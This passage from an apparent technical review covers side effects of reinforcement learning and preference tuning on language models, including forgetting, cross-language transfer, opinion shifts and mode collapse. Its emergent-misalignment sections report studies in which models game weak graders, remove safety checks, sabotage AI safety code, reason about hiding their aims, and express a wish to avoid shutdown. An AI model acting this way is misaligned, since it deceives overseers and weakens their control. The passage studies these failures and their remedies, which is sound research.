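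The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. At either rate, it made little difference whether the student or the teacher wrote the training texts. In a finer comparison on Countdown, training on the teacher's texts caused slightly less forgetting at nearly every learning rate. With forward KL, accuracy on the new task stayed between 71% and 73% in every setting, so the lower rate barely reduced it. On-policy sampling, which trains students on their own texts, helped them solve harder versions of Countdown.

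A high learning rate could explain some of the damage that other studies attribute to SFT. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, the student in Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments, at 0.0001, ten times the rate that did almost no harm in distillation. Padmanabhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.8 on IFEval after SFT at the learning rate that was best for learning the news, and 76.7 at one chosen to limit forgetting. The second rate lowered its score on the news questions only from 40.9 to 36.3.

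Learning rate can't explain the whole difference, though. GRPO also used a learning rate of 0.0001 on the small Llama model, which lost at most 1.6 points. With SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 28 to 39 points even at a learning rate of 0.000005. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate for both methods, and reinforcement learning still had the better trade-off.

These results are easier to reconcile by considering what each method trains the model toward. In distillation, the teacher fixes the target, so student-written and teacher-written texts both lead toward the same distribution. If the final distribution determines forgetting, as the digit experiments suggest, it should matter little which model writes the texts. In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, many policies would be equally good, and sampling from the current one favors those nearby. SFT on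 another model's answers doesn't leave the target open in this way. Piskorz and colleagues also used teachers from the student's own model family, whose answers may be closer to the student's than DeepSeek R1's long solutions are to those of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Rewards learned from preferences

The reinforcement learning runs that forgot less than SFT all used rewards that a program could check. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem relies on such a reward because it assumes answers are either right or wrong. If half of the starting model's answers to a prompt are right, a policy can earn the full reward at a KL of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A reward model gives almost every answer a different score, so a policy earns the maximum only if it always gives the top-scoring answer. If the starting model gave that answer with a probability of one in a million, the KL is 13.8.

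Training against learned or judged scores has damaged skills the training data didn't cover, even with on-policy sampling. This happened in InstructGPT's PPO stage and in the Indian-language model's training on a judge's scores. These cases show that sampling from the current policy gives little protection when a habit that raises the reward, such as writing long answers, hurts one of those skills. Neither project ran SFT and reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint on the same prompts, so the losses aren't evidence that SFT would have forgotten less.

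## Changes in behaviours that no rater judged

Besides changing a model's abilities, reward optimization can affect which language it replies in, which political views it states and which requests it refuses, even if no rater compared answers on these points. Sometimes training strengthens a general trait, such as obedience to instructions, which then appears on every kind of prompt. Sometimes the preferred answers shared another quality that raters weren't asked to judge. In other cases, SFT had already changed the behavior before reward optimization began.

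### Preferences that carry over to other languages

InstructGPT learned almost entirely from English data, but when Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with instructions for writing other stories. This suggests InstructGPT had learned to follow instructions in general, although it often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

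The evidence is anecdotal, since the researchers chose prompts to illustrate the behavior and did not measure how often it occurred. They also compared the finished model with GPT-3, so SFT alone may have produced both the instruction-following and the tendency to reply in English.

InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. Its text was less toxic than GPT-3's when it was told to be respectful, about equally toxic when it had no such instruction, and much more toxic when it was told to be toxic. This may be partly because, during training, the raters put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm.

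Transfer between languages can also happen without SFT. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO directly to mGPT, a pretrained multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They gave the model prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The effect may be smaller for Llama 3 8B because the training method changed less than 2% of its parameters.

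Li and colleagues traced the transfer to neurons that respond to toxic prompts in many languages and make toxic words in many languages more likely. DPO made these neurons less active, so a change learned from English text also affected the other languages. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, possibly because the model had seen less text in these languages and represented them less like English.

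Training a model to refuse malicious instructions seems to transfer less well across languages. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which English refusal training had only a limited effect in other languages, including Chinese, which has plenty of training data. Perhaps a model can avoid toxic words just by reducing activity in a few shared neurons, while refusing requires it to recognize a harmful request and respond in a particular way.

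Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, measured the transfer of general answer quality. They started from Aya 23 8B, which had already been through SFT in 23 languages, and trained it on 50,000 prompts, either all in English or split evenly among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. They compared DPO with RLOO, an on-policy method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's in the languages left out of training:

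| Preference data | Method | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English only | RLOO | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9% | 35.5% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. SFT can't explain these gains because both models in each comparison had been through it. On-policy sampling may have helped, but RLOO also used a learning rate ten times as high as DPO's and a much smaller β, so it may have changed the model more. The reward model agreed with the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on 87.3% of comparisons across the 23 languages, so some of the gain could also come from a style that both rate highly.

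### Shifts in stated opinions

Raters can also encourage a habit unintentionally. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. They had instructed raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that the reward model learned to reward hedging even when the answer was obvious.

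Political opinions could shift in a similar way. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write large sets of test questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They found that more RLHF made models express stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Answers to test questions are weak evidence of what a model would do if someone tried to shut it down.

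*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers with those of US survey respondents. Pretrained models gave answers closest to those of lower-income and politically moderate people. Models tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, wealthier and better-educated people.

The raters' views are a plausible cause of the shift. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. OpenAI also influenced the data by writing the raters' instructions, and its customers did so by supplying the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's networks. But some of the OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues tested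 had received only supervised training on answers that people had written or rated highly, so the reward step can't be the sole cause.

More recent experiments show that raters can influence a model's answers to questions they never judged. For example, Dierking and colleagues trained models on one-sided cultural choices, and the models' answers to new questions favoured the same side. Ordinary preference data are probably less consistently one-sided, so they may affect a model's opinions less.

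### From cheating on code to other misconduct

Training can also cause misconduct on subjects unrelated to the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented nearly identical code as material for a security course. The effect must therefore have depended on the implied reason for writing the code.

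The original experiments used SFT, but a reward can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or bad advice on health, law or car maintenance. As training progressed, the models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions more often. A score contains far less information than a written answer to imitate, so the researchers suspect that the reward strengthened something the model had already learned.

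They also studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task. They compared two versions of a model from the o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks. One had a weak grader and eventually cheated about 80% of the time, while the other had a stricter grader and almost never cheated. Neither gave a malicious answer on the main test of 44 questions. But the cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that blocked its objective. It was not more likely to make up facts about events after its training data ended. Because only the grader differed, SFT can't explain why the two models behaved differently.

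In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported wider effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, in some runs by training it on documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they were open to such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose on every test of other misconduct. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. It also cooperated with people who had harmful plans.

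After standard RLHF on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, reduced misconduct elsewhere by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on nearly every task. As with the security course, changing the apparent meaning of the behavior greatly reduced the spread of misconduct.

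### Evidence for a shared persona

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Training the model on bad advice made a feature they call the "toxic persona" more active. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them.

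"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including villains. Strengthening a villainous persona makes bad advice more likely, which raises the reward, but also brings out the persona's other habits. Some of the o3-mini models that had learned to give bad advice mentioned a persona such as a "bad boy" in their written reasoning.

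Later experiments on open models support much of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four models. Strengthening individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models returned the rate to nearly normal. Web documents linked to the features often contained stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. The form of the training data therefore matters too, perhaps because answering a question trains the assistant's own conduct more directly than continuing a story does.

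*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether the persona was necessary for the spread. It identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. Removing them from the weight updates only reduced misalignment to 26.6%. This is evidence against the idea that the misconduct is just a side effect of weight updates for the narrow task.

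Fine-tuning may also cause misalignment by eroding a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of refusal training can't be the main cause. In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than those with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more when it writes its own training answers.

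A single persona doesn't fully explain where misconduct appears. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one of 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarizing). The misconduct spread more to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. For example, training on bad medical advice tends to affect financial advice more than medical summaries. This may be partly because some tasks leave more room for harmful answers that still make sense. The task also mattered more in an artificial dataset where the researchers controlled how similar the tasks and subjects were.

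Askin and colleagues also showed that misconduct can spread even when the training prompts are harmless. They had an aligned student model answer harmless questions and trained it with on-policy distillation, using a misaligned teacher model to score its tokens. The student became misaligned even though it never trained on text written by the teacher. Distillation from an earlier checkpoint can restore lost abilities, as in the work on Indian-language models, but it may also pass on that checkpoint's misconduct.

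### Reversing the spread or hiding it

Broad misalignment is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of malicious answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers from almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero. Stopping training early can also prevent it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that misalignment appeared late in supervised fine-tuning, after the model had mostly learned the task. Stopping before misalignment appeared kept 93% of the task performance on average. Early stopping would be less useful in Anthropic's experiment, where other misconduct rose as soon as the model learned to cheat.

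Problems may remain after such a repair even when the score is low. Wang and colleagues found that some kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps of repair. A model trained with inoculation prompting may still misbehave when given prompts like those used in training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that learned to write insecure code under a prompt telling them to be malicious. They behaved well with no special prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought out broad misconduct, and a prompt that only mentioned writing code also had some effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that other common remedies can also leave misconduct that returns in contexts resembling the training data. Training on the model's own answers only partly prevented this.

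Inoculation can also interfere with learning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt telling the model to be evil and malicious. The prompt prevented broad misalignment well in a 32-billion-parameter model but less well in a 7-billion-parameter one. In reinforcement learning, pushing a model toward an evil trait sometimes prevented it from learning the task at all. Anthropic's prompt only gave permission to cheat, which may be why its model kept earning the reward.

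### Safety behavior that fades under later training

Later training can weaken refusals even when its data contain nothing harmful. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen models to respond safely to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or GSM8K mathematics problems. Safety scores fell as the models moved further from their starting points, though they fell less in larger models.

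Raters' choices can't explain this decline because the later training was SFT with no preference reward. The training answers do what the prompt asks, so they may have strengthened a general habit of compliance. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study that supports this explanation. In it, Qi and colleagues weakened refusals by training on a few harmless examples of an assistant that always accepts instructions. Interference through shared parameters could cause the same decline without any such habit.

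When Sabbaghi and colleagues instead continued training the models with reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the reward itself seems to have contributed. The training prompts included complex tasks that called for long answers, and the models' answers to these tasks grew longer. Their answers to harmful requests also became more detailed, and therefore more dangerous.

Sabbaghi and colleagues propose making safety behavior more durable during the original reward step. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), considers all the policies that later training could reach within a fixed KL divergence of the current one, and maximizes the reward of the worst of them. For a given prompt, the worst policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−r/λ) and rescales. This is the formula for the optimal RLHF policy with the sign of the reward reversed. Leaving out the ordinary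 KL penalty, the quantity to maximize becomes

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)],

where the average is over the current policy's answers and a smaller λ puts more weight on bad ones. When rewards vary little, this is approximately their mean minus their variance divided by 2λ.

Suppose one policy always gets a safety score of 0.8, while another scores 1 on 85% of its answers and 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.85, so GRPO would prefer it. With λ = 0.2, FRPO values the first at 0.8 and the second at

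−0.2 × ln(0.85 × e^(−5) + 0.15) ≈ 0.37.

The second policy is more fragile because later training could make its unsafe answers more common.

In the experiments, models trained with FRPO started with about the same safety scores as those trained with GRPO but refused harmful requests more often after further training. They also learned the new task about as well. After training on GSM8K, the FRPO version of Mistral solved 56.2% of the test problems and the GRPO version 55.5%. FRPO also helped preserve mathematical skill. When Sabbaghi and colleagues trained mathematics models on code, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 73.0% to 42.3% for the GRPO model but only to 64.5% for the FRPO model with the best λ, while the coding scores were nearly equal.

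FRPO's protection depends on how far later training moves the policy on the original safety prompts. Training on mathematics doesn't directly limit that distance, so a long or aggressive run could exceed the limit FRPO assumes. When the later training rewarded helpfulness, the settings that best preserved safety led to slightly smaller gains in helpfulness.

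## Loss of diversity and mode collapse

A request for a joke about coffee has thousands of good answers, but a tuned model may tell the same joke every time. This is called mode collapse, where a policy concentrates its probability on a few of many acceptable answers. Raters compare individual answers, so the preference data doesn't measure variety, no matter how many prompts they judge.

### How researchers measure variety

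Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. At each position it is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible token, and researchers average it over the positions in an answer. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a token the model is sure of gives 0. The measure is easy to compute, but it doesn't distinguish a choice between "big" and "large" from a choice between two plots.

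Semantic diversity is how much whole answers differ in meaning. To measure it, researchers sample several answers to one prompt and use a separate model to turn each into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity score is the average distance between pairs of lists. Researchers can also have a language model label each answer, for instance by where a story is set, and calculate the entropy of the labels.

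Coverage is the share of all valid answers that appear in a set of samples. If a model names only ten different US states in 100 attempts, its coverage is 20%. Measuring coverage requires a complete list of valid answers, which exists for states but not for stories.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

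A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a pass@256 of 92% on that problem. Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it does not distinguish a model with ten ways of solving a problem from a model with one.

### Why rewards for single answers favor a few of them

Suppose a prompt has three good answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected reward gives no credit for using all three, so only the KL penalty can preserve any variety. Under the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, the results are:

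| Rewards | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A leads by 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A leads by 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

A lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of A against each of the others by e.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. If so, better optimization would not prevent it. The paper describes a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A reward model almost never gives two outputs the same score, so a tiny and perhaps meaningless difference between two good stories can determine which one the trained model keeps producing.

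When a program checks the answers, all correct answers get the same reward and keep their original proportions, so C stays less likely than A at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another cause of collapse, since the reference model may already give one correct answer nearly all the probability. In that case, though, the probability was concentrated before reward optimization began.

Training can also remove more diversity than the optimum would. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B received equal reward for writing "1" or "2". Across several strengths of the penalty, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer. Most settled on "1", which the original model preferred. At the optimum, the two answers would have kept their original ratio, so the runs that settled on "2" can't have reached it.

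Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this kind of collapse to the path that training takes. They model a policy as a direct choice among outcomes, each with its own logit, and follow the gradient of the expected reward. The ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

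where a is the advantage. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the commoner one gets a larger push because its probability multiplies the advantage. Take a model that gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The first correct answer starts out three times as likely as the second. Under this equation it is about 8 times as likely when accuracy reaches 90%, and about 24 times as likely at 99%.

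With a KL penalty in the expected reward, the same gradient would eventually bring the two correct answers back to a ratio of three to one. Sinha and colleagues' equation has no such penalty, so they go too far in calling collapse inevitable under this objective regardless of exploration or regularization. In practice, training may stop long before the ratio recovers, and many recent recipes use no KL penalty.

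Both groups propose changing the rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues add β × ln(reference probability of a common good answer / reference probability of the answer being rewarded) to the reward of each good answer. In the example with three answers, B gains 0.07 and C gains 0.18, and the optimal policy gives each answer a probability of one third. With the new rewards, the model produced both numbers about equally often in many runs on the "1" or "2" task. The results on creative questions were weaker. With Qwen3-1.7B, the average number of distinct answers was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and between 4.14 and 4.62 with the new rewards, but the standard errors were about 0.25. Semantic diversity fell about as much as with ordinary training.

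Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group of samples, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region and the corrected version found all four. The method requires a rule for when two answers count as the same outcome, which is simple for positions on a grid but much harder to write for stories.

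### Raters' preference for familiar text

Raters may themselves supply the small leads that the KL formula magnifies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar and predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log reference(y|x),

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. In the optimal policy, the second term becomes exp((α/β) log reference), which is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. The optimum is therefore proportional to

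reference(y|x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2. Three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then end up at 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A bias in the raters thus sharpens the distribution even if the reward model predicts their choices perfectly.

To look for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a pretrained model, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5.

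The pairs are good evidence that the raters favored more likely text, but not that they favored it because it was familiar. Of two equally correct answers, the more likely one may also be clearer or better organized. The estimates also can't be used directly in the exponent, because the researchers fitted them to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. The exponent would then be only 1.06 at β = 0.1, but 6.7 at β = 0.001.

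Typicality bias can't explain a collapse under a program-checked reward, because no rater is involved.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee together with the probability of each. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to whatever the prompt requests, and that the most typical list of five jokes contains different jokes. They tested this on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five answers without probabilities. The table gives average semantic diversity on a scale from 0 to 100:

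| Task | One answer | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The method recovers an estimated 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Human judges also found its outputs more varied, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Much of the missing variety must therefore have been suppressed rather than erased.

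Asking for several answers produced most of the improvement, and asking for probabilities added less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports mixed results from asking for probabilities on questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, asking for probabilities lowered coverage from 92.8% to 87.2% in one prompt format and raised it from 76.3% to 77.6% in another. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved in both formats, by 1.4 and 6.3 points.

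Asking for variety also relies on the model following the request, and preference training can make a model less steerable. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked tuned Qwen and Llama models to write several different stories in one conversation. This increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

### Where in training variety disappears

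An early study by Robert Kirk and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), linked the loss of diversity to the reward step. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that the study found RLHF with PPO made summaries less varied, both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts, but found no meaningful difference on instruction following.

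Later work puts much of the loss earlier in training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured semantic diversity at every stage of Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models. The Think version learned from long reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on more varied examples without reasoning. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. Changes in the table are percentages of the base model's diversity:

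| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct figure for SFT is smaller than Think's because training on the more varied examples restored some of the diversity that Think's SFT had removed. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data composition matters as much as the training method. Reinforcement learning reduced diversity only a little on average, but on GSM8K's school mathematics problems it removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version, perhaps by concentrating probability on one way of solving each problem.

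Some of this loss is desirable, because a model's answers also become less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with correct answers only. On the instruction-following test IFEval, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it came from reduced variety among correct answers. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, only 38% remained.

The finished Think model told more similar stories than the base model, but in more varied language. Semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so measuring wording alone can mislead. A language model judge still preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Users may therefore gain more from the better writing than they lose from the sameness, at least if each reads only one story.

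#### Larger models

Springer and colleagues compared base models with their tuned counterparts in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the Llama 3 family, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge model labeled eight attributes of each story, such as its genre, location and main character's name. The stories became more varied with model size among the base models but less varied with size among the tuned models.

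They attribute the reversal to SFT. In their own training runs, the models that fitted the SFT data most closely wrote the least varied answers, and adding more examples reduced variety further. Large models fit the data better, so they copy its narrow range of subjects more closely. The released models had also been through other training stages, so the comparison between families doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

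One remedy separates what the model writes about from how it writes. During pretraining, each document follows a short description of its topic and other features. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the answers that go with such descriptions, but not on the descriptions themselves. Given a prompt, the finished model first writes a description, drawing on the range of subjects it saw in pretraining, and then writes an answer that fits. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between tuned and base models.

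#### Models that vary too much

Whether a model's answers are too uniform depends on the target. If 90% of people give the same answer to a survey question, a model that simulates them should usually give it too. Skobelev and colleagues compare models with people using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If three possible answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the collision probability is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. The ratio of the model's collision probability to that of the human answers is above 1 if the model repeats itself too much and below 1 if it varies too much.

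Three of the four instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on social surveys, a clear sign of collapse. For programs, which were compared by structural similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs differed from each other more than human solutions did.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved the median ratios toward 1 from both directions. This is compatible with the damage SFT did to Olmo 3, because SFT pulls a model toward the variety of its training data, and answers from thousands of survey respondents vary more than the outputs of Olmo 3's two teacher models. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the collision probabilities of the people and the model differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them, averaged over the human answers. For example, a divergence of 0.01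 means they differ by at most 0.1.

### Whether collapse spreads to other prompts

If mode collapse affected only the prompts used in training, uncovered skills would keep their variety. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics problems with a checkable reward. They counted rigid phrases, meaning sequences of three words or symbols that appeared in at least half of the model's answers to a problem. The counts below cover the phrases that carried the mathematical reasoning:

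| Training step | Problems in the training set | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |

As the researchers conclude, unseen problems kept more of their variability than training problems did, but the number of rigid phrases on unseen problems still roughly quadrupled between steps 50 and 200. The number of distinct solution structures shows a similar pattern. 45% of the training problems had at most two structures, compared with 22% of the unseen ones.

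They also built a detector that samples several answers to a prompt and measures how closely the most similar ones match. Across eight models, given one training problem and one unseen problem, it would identify the training problem about 70% of the time on average, so scores for the two groups overlap a good deal. This figure may overstate the effect of training for some of the models, because many of the unseen problems came from hard competitions, and answers to hard problems may vary more regardless of training.

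All of these problems involve reasoning, so they show only that narrowing spreads within a domain. Stories are a better test of whether it spreads further. In the study of Olmo 3, the finished Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of the base model's semantic diversity on story prompts, while the RL-Zero models kept nearly all of it. Rewards for mathematics, code and instruction following seem not to have narrowed story writing, but they did not improve the stories either. The losses in the finished models may not have spread from another domain, since their broad SFT and preference data could have included creative writing requests.

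A learned reward model could spread mode collapse to prompts outside the training set more than a program that checks answers does. If the reward model favors typical text or one style of answer on every prompt, training can strengthen a general tendency to write that way. The RL-Zero runs don't rule this out. A direct test would have to train on one kind of open-ended prompt with a learned reward and measure variety on another kind.

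### The dispute over pass@k

Narrowing can also remove solutions that a model rarely found before training. For example, a base model might solve one problem on 50% of its attempts and another on 2%. After training, it might solve the first on 90% of its attempts and never solve the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt would rise from 26% to 45%, but average pass@256 would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

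Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many models trained with RLVR on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it already had but doesn't give it new ones. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

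With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

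Critics accept that pass@k often falls but dispute what the fall means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that overall pass@k can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of old ones. They argue that ordinary training makes this likely. In a typical run, the model attempts each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at almost 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions the model finds most often.

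Their example is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss with almost no reduction in accuracy.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. There were no correct answers to reinforce, so training could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the base model being an upper limit. Ordinary GRPO can't learn from these problems because every attempt gets the same reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies the same obstacle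 and argues that the model needs some outside structure before it can learn from the reward on its hardest problems.

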